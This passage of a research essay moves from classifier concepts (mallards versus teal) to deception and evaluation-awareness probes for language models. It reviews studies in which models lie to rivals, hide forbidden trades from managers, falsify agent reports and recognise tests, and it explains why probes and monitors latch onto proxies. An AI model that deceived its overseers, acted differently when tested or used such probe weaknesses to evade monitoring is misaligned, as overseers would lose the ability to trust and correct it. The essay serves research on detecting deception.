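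Quine's reply explains why nobody worries about tealards, but it gives us much less reason to rule out ordinary proxies. He observed that colour dominates our inborn sense of similarity although it matters little in fundamental science. A learner with a sense of similarity like ours would find "green-headed duck" a very natural category, perhaps more natural than one that includes both drakes and hens. Moreover, a network's sense of similarity comes from its architecture and training data, and natural selection has not tested it.

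So a finite test always leaves rivals. If there were only ten photographs in the world and the auditor had tested six, there would still be 2⁴ = 16 ways to classify the other four. A random sample does limit the rivals that nobody has named. By the earlier calculation, a model that makes no mistakes on 60 random photographs probably isn't following any rule that disagrees with "mallard" on more than about 5% of photographs from that source. But it may still be following a rule that disagrees on photographs the source never supplies. An audit can eliminate the rivals that someone thought to test and limit how often unknown ones lead to mistakes in familiar conditions, but it can't prove that the concepts match.

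Saul Kripke found a more general doubt in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defined "quus" as a rule that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Nothing in the person's past answers shows whether they meant plus or quus by "+". Their dispositions don't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes. If this argument works, it applies to the ornithologists who wrote the specification as much as to the model, so it gives no special reason to distrust the model.

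### Reasons to expect agreement

People nevertheless agree about new cases most of the time, and there are reasons to hope that models will agree with them. One is simplicity. "Mallard" has a shorter description than "tealard", at least in English, and learning methods often favour simpler rules. In Bayesian terms, if *A* and *B* are rival concepts and *D* is the data, then

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

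When both concepts fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the choice between them depends only on the learner's prior preference, however many photographs there are. A preference for simplicity then rules out "tealard", but it can also favour the proxy. For a network that receives pixels, a patch of glossy green is surely simpler to detect than whatever drakes, hens and ducklings have in common.

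Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. We generalise with "green" because people have often used it successfully in predictions, and nobody has done so with "grue". A language model may learn such habits from its training text, but an image classifier that receives "mallard" only as class number 47 learns nothing from how people have used the word. An entrenched category can also be wrong for a particular purpose, as "fish" was for whale anatomy.

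Goodman also described "overhypotheses", general expectations about which properties go together, such as "birds of one species usually share a bill shape". Children seem to learn some of them. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites an experiment in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, then began to extend other new names by shape too. The paper's own networks, trained to predict sequences, could retrieve examples they had met but didn't form a general rule of this kind. This counts against assuming that a network that has learned many species by bill shape will rely on bill shape when it learns the next one.

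### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most ambitious reason for optimism comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary *f*(*X*) of some system *X* that keeps whatever matters for predicting distant things *Y*:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

An engineer can often ignore a gear's atoms and predict its effect on the rest of a machine from its angle of rotation alone. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims that most human concepts work like this and that many kinds of learners converge on roughly the same ones. If so, a capable model should learn the concept "mallard" for the same reason biologists did.

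*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong essay, follows John Maxwell in distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, people and machines converge on one definitive abstraction. In the "useful" version, there are a limited number of good abstractions, and a model is likely to find ours among them. The useful version is more plausible for ducks, since "mallard", "male mallard" and "dabbling duck" all support predictions. But an auditor can't infer from it which of these concepts the model uses when it answers "mallard".

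Recent evidence is mixed, and much of it is indirect. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (September 2026) reported that models trained on text and pictures could learn from pictures alone whether a new noun was singular or plural. The part of the models' activations that controlled agreement for familiar nouns, as in "the dogs are", also controlled it for the new ones. This is good evidence that a model can form a category that goes beyond the word patterns it learned from. It doesn't show that different models form the same category, and grammatical number is an easy case because English sentences mark it constantly.

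In August 2026, *Exemplars in Disguise* cast doubt on another apparent sign of abstraction. *Humans and transformer LMs* had argued that March that language models learn general classes of verbs before they learn how individual verbs behave. *Exemplars in Disguise* simulated learners that only memorised each verb separately and had no classes. When these learners adjusted their estimates cautiously, differences between classes still appeared before differences within them. So a network that separates ducks from geese before it separates mallards from teal hasn't necessarily learned a general concept of a duck.

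In July, Landau and Keren criticised the strongest claim of convergence, the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh's team measured how similar pairs of inputs were in one model's activations and compared the results with another model's. Larger and better models agreed more, even when one handled text and the other images. The team suggested that the models were approaching a common representation of reality. But Landau and Keren report that when Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger models, many of these effects disappeared, though some agreement about local structure remained.

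Landau and Keren add that even perfect agreement wouldn't solve the disjunction problem. Two networks trained on photographs of drakes could assign the same similarity to every pair of birds because both had learned "green-headed duck". Models also converge on errors, as Anderson and colleagues' five bird classifiers did.

Older evidence against the hypothesis concerns what learners can detect. The LessWrong essay discusses a finding that image networks rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. Perhaps only the first would acquire a concept of blue. A defender can attribute the difference to the data, and a commenter on the LessWrong essay makes a similar point, that people recognise snow as a distinct thing the first time they encounter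 it. This defence is fair, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful for an audit. If models converge on our concepts only when they have data like ours, we have no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on photographs of drakes to do so.

The hypothesis is most persuasive for models that have to predict many different things. A model that has learned about nests, diets, calls and migration would gain a lot from a single category for the species, while a classifier that only gives each picture one label would gain very little.

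### Regularities that people have not named

A mismatch with human categories may also mean that the model has found something people have missed. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unconscious movements. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed through accidental cues. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using features that hold up on new data but for which humans have no concept.

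Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it predicted about two thirds of the structures as accurately as experiments could measure them. A staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that year that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. The example shows that prediction can advance faster than understanding, but it is weaker evidence that the program has a particular unnamed concept, since nobody had identified one.

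Zoology has clearer cases of correct categories that look like mistakes. In 1990, a model that grouped tapetails with whalefishes would have been marked wrong, although tapetails are the young and whalefishes the females of one family. A model that separated adults from young birds in NABirds' "tan-striped/immature" class of sparrows would disagree with the labels but correctly distinguish the birds by age.

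An auditor who suspects something similar with the teal should check whether the 18 hens share anything the photographs didn't show. Suppose DNA tests found that 15 of the 18 came from one breeding population, compared with 6 of the other 42. The variable would have picked up a real regularity, and the auditor should try to confirm it on new birds photographed with other cameras at other sites. If the 18 shared only a photographer, an accidental cue would be more likely. The survey's count would be wrong in either case, because the teal aren't mallards. But if the regularity were real, the auditor would be mistaken to report that the model had merely learned a superficial proxy.

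### Signs that favour a mistake

The checks below are proposals that extend these theories to networks, since none of the theories provides a ready-made test for an image classifier. They still need testing on models whose concepts are already known.

The first test is to use clearer photographs. In this invented example, two models do equally well on ordinary ones. If a model has the concept "mallard" but misapplies it to teal, its response to teal should fall as the photographs get clearer. If its category includes some teal, the response should persist or rise. Mallard hens serve as a control, since a model might respond less to all sharp pictures.

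| Photographs | Mallard hens, both models | Teal hens, model A | Teal hens, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Sharp and close | 97% | 3% | 33% |

Model A's responses to teal look like mistakes, while model B's look like part of its category. The auditor should also photograph each teal several times. If B responds to the same birds each time, its category probably includes birds like them. If its response to a bird changes from one picture to the next, the cause is more likely something about the pictures.

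Fodor would object that A's variable might mean "mallard" in good light and "mallard or teal" in bad light. The table doesn't rule this out, but a single concept with some errors explains the same figures more simply. It also predicts that A will mistake other small brown ducks for mallards only when the view is poor.

The second check is to add evidence. Suppose a model scores each photograph by the log odds that the bird is a mallard, starting from even odds, and the photographs provide independent evidence, so the scores can be added. If three photographs of one teal score +0.4, −1.8 and −1.2, the total is −2.6, and the probability of "mallard" falls from 60% after the first photograph to 7% after all three. For a model whose category includes this teal, the scores might be +0.4, +0.9 and +0.7, which raise the probability to 88%.

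This idea has some support in philosophy. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that what a state represents depends partly on how an agent detects its own errors and improves, and not only on its history. A classifier with fixed weights that receives one picture can't detect its errors or improve. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) similarly argues that a language model can correct a new error only if it has a live source of evidence, such as a sensor or a search tool, that is sufficiently independent of the original answer. The auditor should therefore supply new evidence, such as a view of the bill or a recording of the call, and not just ask "Are you sure?" The auditor should also challenge correct answers about mallard hens in the same way, because a model that changes its answer every time it is challenged isn't correcting errors.

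The third check applies to models that can take several pictures at once. The auditor shows a mallard hen beside a teal hen and asks which is a mallard, allowing "both" and "neither" as answers. If a model that called the teal a mallard when shown it alone now rejects it, the model has the information to tell the two apart and failed to use it before. If it answers "both", its category is probably broader. Asking which bird is more like a mallard wouldn't distinguish these cases, since a model with the concept "mallard or teal-like duck" would also choose the mallard.

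The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that some errors may be the same every time. If objects have no colours, our experience of colour is always wrong, and better light won't correct it. A model might likewise have the concept "mallard" but also a fixed false belief that mallard hens can have a teal's small dark bill. It would then accept clear photographs of teal as mallards, and side-by-side comparison wouldn't help. If the model can answer questions, an auditor could uncover the belief by asking it to describe a mallard hen's bill. With a plain classifier, the auditor may be unable to tell such a belief from a broader concept that includes teal, but the remedy for both is to retrain the classifier on clear, correctly labelled photographs of teal hens and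 test it on teal it hasn't seen.

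## Applying the tests to deception and evaluation awareness

A DNA test can check whether a bird labeled a teal is one, but auditors of language models often look for things that have no such test. Two of these are deception and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Both matter because people judge a model partly by what it tells them and partly by how it behaves in tests. Researchers have trained many probes to detect the two from a model's activations, and the probes often score well on the datasets their makers chose. A probe could get such a score by detecting a surface property that correlates with deception or evaluation awareness in that dataset, as a detector of green heads would on a collection of drakes.

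### What counts as deception

The auditor has to write the definition of deception, because there is no checklist for it like the ornithologists'. A false statement is the easiest category to check. Many researchers define a lie as stating something one believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Lies and strategic deception both involve beliefs, and Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief.

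| What the model does | False statement | Lie | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an outdated answer that it has no reason to doubt | yes | no | no |
| Says the opposite of the truth, sarcastically | yes, taken literally | no, on most views | no |
| Plays a flat-earther and insists that the Earth is flat | yes | disputed | no, if the user asked for the character |
| Gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, after training on that trigger | yes | unclear | probably not |
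| Tells a customer only those true facts that will mislead | no | no | yes, if misleading is the aim |
| Hides a forbidden trade by giving its manager a false report | yes | yes, unless it treats the scene as fiction | yes, with the same exception |

Smith and colleagues explain cases like Alice's using levels of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, regardless of how it behaves. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the bluff is strategic, and the model that misinforms Alice is probably more like the opossum.

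Evaluation awareness also needs a definition. Whether a prompt belongs to a test depends on the person who sent it, who usually knows, and not on whether the model recognises the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) divide the model's recognition into three questions: whether it behaves differently in tests, whether its activations differ, and whether the difference in activations causes the change in behaviour.

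### Whether deception is one kind

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't check directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when an attribute has no accepted independent measure, researchers should ask whether test scores relate to other observations as a theory of the attribute predicts. They called this construct validity. Psychologists later named two parts of it: convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same attribute agree, and discriminant validity, which means that they don't agree too closely with measures of something else. Measures of deception should therefore agree with one another more than with measures of joking or fiction.

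Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 classification, added seven harmless controls, and trained a probe for each on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. For each probe, they gave the model the same true statements after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one, and trained the probe to tell which instruction came before them. They then scored the same responses with the different probes and grouped probes whose scores rose and fell together.

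| Cluster | Probes | Correlations within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84–0.97 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52–0.90 |
| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.58–0.74 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | only one probe |
| 5 | The seven controls, including jokes, role-play and honest ignorance | 0.47–0.84 |

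The controls form a separate cluster, which is a good sign for discriminant validity. The four deception clusters are harder to interpret. Forgery and counterfeiting are nearly the same thing but fall into different clusters, and forgery is grouped with white lies. Since each type had only one pair of instructions, the clusters may partly reflect how the researchers worded them. Testing several differently worded pairs for each type would help settle this, because pairs of the same type should cluster together if the clusters reflect the type of deception.

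Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. But the honest and dishonest examples differed only in their instructions, so a probe could also succeed by detecting the instruction. A side experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) supports this worry. Probes could tell the honest instruction from the deceptive one even when the response gave no answer and so contained no lie.

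Probes also transfer poorly from one type of lie to another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a simple probe on four types of lie told by Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.84 for false claims about the model's identity, 0.56 when the model hid what it knew about a user's gender, and 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A score of 0.13 means the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained separately on each type reached between 0.82 and 1.00, so the activations contained a detectable signal for each type, though that signal may have been a quirk of the examples used for that type.

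A deception detector can transfer poorly even if deception is a single kind, just as a detector trained on male mallards may fail on females. But male and female mallards belong together because they interbreed, while a white lie, a forgery and a misleading silence share only their purpose. That makes deception less like "mallard" than like "predator", a category ecologists use for animals that hunt, whatever their ancestry.

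Smith and colleagues give a similar example from chess. A program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal variable for them. It finds each one by searching through possible moves. If deception in language models is like this, an auditor may find no single variable for it even in a model that deceives often.

### Tests that look like tests

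Format is the obvious proxy for being in a test, because benchmark questions are often multiple-choice items or tidy word problems and ordinary requests rarely are. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed format with context to make four groups, much as Waterbirds crosses birds with backgrounds. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, the two groups in which format matches context, and trained a second probe on all four groups. Both probes used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

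| Prompts | Labelled "evaluation" by the standard probe | Labelled "evaluation" by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a test of dialogue reasoning | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The last row shows that the standard probe follows format. The probe flagged almost none of the requests that Devbunova rewrote in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, so formal language wasn't the cause. Small faults in the test cases changed the results considerably. In an early version, some rewritten questions accidentally contained answers, and the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice ones. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94–95%.

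The second probe's success is less convincing. The casual test prompts are opening lines of dialogues, which need not reveal that they come from a test. Even a model excellent at recognising tests might reasonably treat them as ordinary conversation, so the standard probe's 0% may not be an error. The second probe could also have learned the style of the dialogues and that of another language model, which had rewritten the user requests. Devbunova describes the dialogue group as an approximation. Holding out a whole source of prompts, as Nolting and colleagues held out a zoo, would be a stricter test.

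*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter contrast, with 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as a user's request. The matching removes format as an explanation, but some of the test prompts mention a benchmark or a test. A probe trained on these pairs might detect talk about tests, which also occurs when a teacher asks for help writing an exam.

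Nayan and colleagues asked models which prompts in Devbunova's four groups came from evaluations. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, which is about chance. The best of 32 models reached 0.622. Probes did better in a different test, which used reworded questions from another collection. Rewording lowered Gemma's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues infer that the model still represents the difference between evaluation and deployment, but the probe could instead have been using the questions' topics, which rewording leaves unchanged.

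Among six measures of evaluation awareness, only one of the 15 possible pairs had a statistically significant correlation across models. That pair was skill at recognising tests and resistance to changes in how a harmful request was framed. With about 35 models, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.33 wouldn't be significant, and noisy measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Even so, six good measures of one trait should agree much better than this. An auditor who reports that a model is "evaluation-aware" therefore needs to name the measure.

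### Sarcasm, recitals and flat-earthers

An answer can contain falsehoods or deceptive lines without being meant to fool anyone, just as the shoveler has the green head but is the wrong species. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on such answers. In one test, the model answered sarcastically, and in another, it played an actor reciting a student's false excuse for late work. One probe had been trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

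Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the model's answers as deceptive when it was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a line, but fewer than 36% when it was translating or paraphrasing deceptive lines. Their results differed most for a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, and the other probe flagged 4%.

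The high rates are strong evidence that these two probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, while the low rates are weaker evidence that they can isolate it. In the published examples, the model surrounds its translation or paraphrase with honest comments. The probes average their scores over the whole response, so these comments may have diluted the signal. Both probes also did fairly well on answers by an alien visitor to Earth, but in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

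von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied sincere false belief on a larger scale. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each answering as itself and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a believer in Ptolemy's astronomy. They then tested eight earlier probes. Most did well at first, but each false answer followed an instruction to play a character and each true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction.

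The researchers also built tests in which the truth and a suspected proxy favor different answers. One test asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then offers a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". A probe that tracks obedience to the instruction will rank the wrong answer as more truthful. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three earlier probes and the researchers' own.

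| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

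The third probe stayed accurate when both answers followed the same instruction, probably because the instructions in its training data hadn't predicted the label either. It still failed the obedience test badly. The researchers' own probe passed every test, but they had designed its training examples to break the same correlations the tests examine. There are probably other proxies that these tests don't cover. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three proxy tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

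The correct answer also differs between the two studies. Gupta and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags a medieval peasant's false beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as an error when a probe fails to flag a medieval physician's false beliefs. They define a lie by what the model would say in its usual assistant role, because users receive the same misinformation whatever the model's motive. A company might sensibly choose this definition if it is worried about misinformation, or the other if it is worried about scheming. The same probe could pass an audit under one definition and fail under the other.

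### Training a probe only on honest answers

Jayabahu's main experiment recreates the problem of a collection with no hens. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either one.

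With rivals the two are opposites, so the same probe's two scores must add up to one:

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals, which means 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give. A probe trained on both types of conversation reached 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

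Good results on honest conversations don't show whether a probe has this problem. In another model, two probes correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, but their AUROCs on the same conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

The successful probe has limits too. It had about twice as many training examples, and it may only detect a copy of the number in the prompt. The model also seems to make little use of what the probe detects, because when Jayabahu pushed the activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

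Adding conversations with rivals fixed the probe, much as adding hens would fix a mallard probe. Jayabahu could label those conversations because the game determined the true number. A company checking whether its model ever deceives doesn't have a similar set of labelled lies.

### Why the examples are hard to label

Smith and colleagues consider this shortage the main obstacle to progress. To show that a detector works on strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

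A strategy can be hard to tell from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. An auditor can test a model in a similar way by changing what the other person knows and what is at stake. In this invented example, two models have made a forbidden trade and must report to a manager.

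| Situation | False reports, model A | False reports, model B |
|---|---|---|
| The manager doesn't know, and the truth would end the trading | 80% | 80% |
| The manager has already seen the records | 10% | 78% |
| The truth would have no consequences | 15% | 79% |

Model A's reports depend on what the manager knows and what a lie would achieve, as we would expect from strategic deception, while Model B's look like a habit. But a model that was merely writing the part of a dishonest trader could produce Model A's pattern, because a believable dishonest trader wouldn't tell a pointless lie.

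Role-play is a separate difficulty because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. Many collections of model lies depend on role-play. In one scene from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must tell the President whether the classified documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and calm face. Smith and colleagues first asked it whether such prompts were plausible, but worried that a yes-or-no question might itself make the model notice how artificial they were. When they instead asked who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

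A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. But it almost always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. They think the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie, even though it contradicts what the same model says elsewhere.

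People who study animals face these problems too, but they can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. In an ordinary conversation the model also only produces text, so there is no separate action to compare with its words.

The evidence for a model's intent is mostly its words, actions and activations, which the detectors also use. If a probe and a human labeller disagree about an apparent lie, there may be no third source to settle it. An ornithologist, by contrast, can establish a mallard hen's species from her DNA or her breeding, without consulting any classifier. Her species also stays the same from one photograph to the next, whereas a model's beliefs may change with the prompt.

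Collections can also have ordinary labelling faults. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt never told the model the fact it was supposed to misrepresent. In one scenario, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation. The prompt doesn't say that the donation never happened, but the judge marks the model as deceptive if it complies. High agreement between judges doesn't make the labels correct if they all rely on the same faulty description.

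### Better contrasts, narrower probes and other evidence

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem. One is to use cases in which the model writes out a plan to mislead someone. These are easy to label, but a detector that does well on them may only be detecting written plans. Another is to study models that act as well as talk, since an action can contradict a statement. For example, if a programming agent reports having run tests, researchers can check the log to see whether it did, but they can't tell from the log why the agent made a false report.

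Better contrast sets can rule out particular proxies, as von Klinski's and Jayabahu's experiments did. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also tries to establish what the model believes. It elicits the belief with a multiple-choice question, pressures the model to change its answer, and tests whether a probe can tell if the new answer matches the belief. This is better than assuming that the model believes whatever is true. But the evidence for the belief is still the model's own answer, and the pressure might have changed that belief.

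The same study found that probes can be useful in practice. In tests of sabotage by AI agents, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model monitor did, with both at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The largest gap for any agent was 25 to 28 percentage points.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend probes aimed at one type of deception. Over ten collections, their generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each collection gave 0.797, but this exaggerates the benefit because they chose after seeing the results. In a fairer test, on new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, though it ranked among the three best probes for only eight. A narrow target also lets an auditor choose a type of deception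 whose facts can be checked, such as false reports about test results.

A probe can also be one of several sources of evidence, in which case it has a lower standard to meet. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and what causes that behavior. Evidence of what a model does can justify closer monitoring, but a claim about its intent needs evidence about causes, including interventions and tests of rival explanations.

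*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, presents its probes as a complement to checks on behaviour. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained falsification and the 2% rate applied to whole runs, the probe would flag about six of the 10, along with about 20 runs without falsification. Because the rate was measured per turn, runs with many turns would produce more false alarms.

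Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the records of the runs. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state, so its high AUROC can't be evidence that it detected Gemini's intent. It detected something in the records that correlates with falsification, which is enough to help a person decide which runs to read first.
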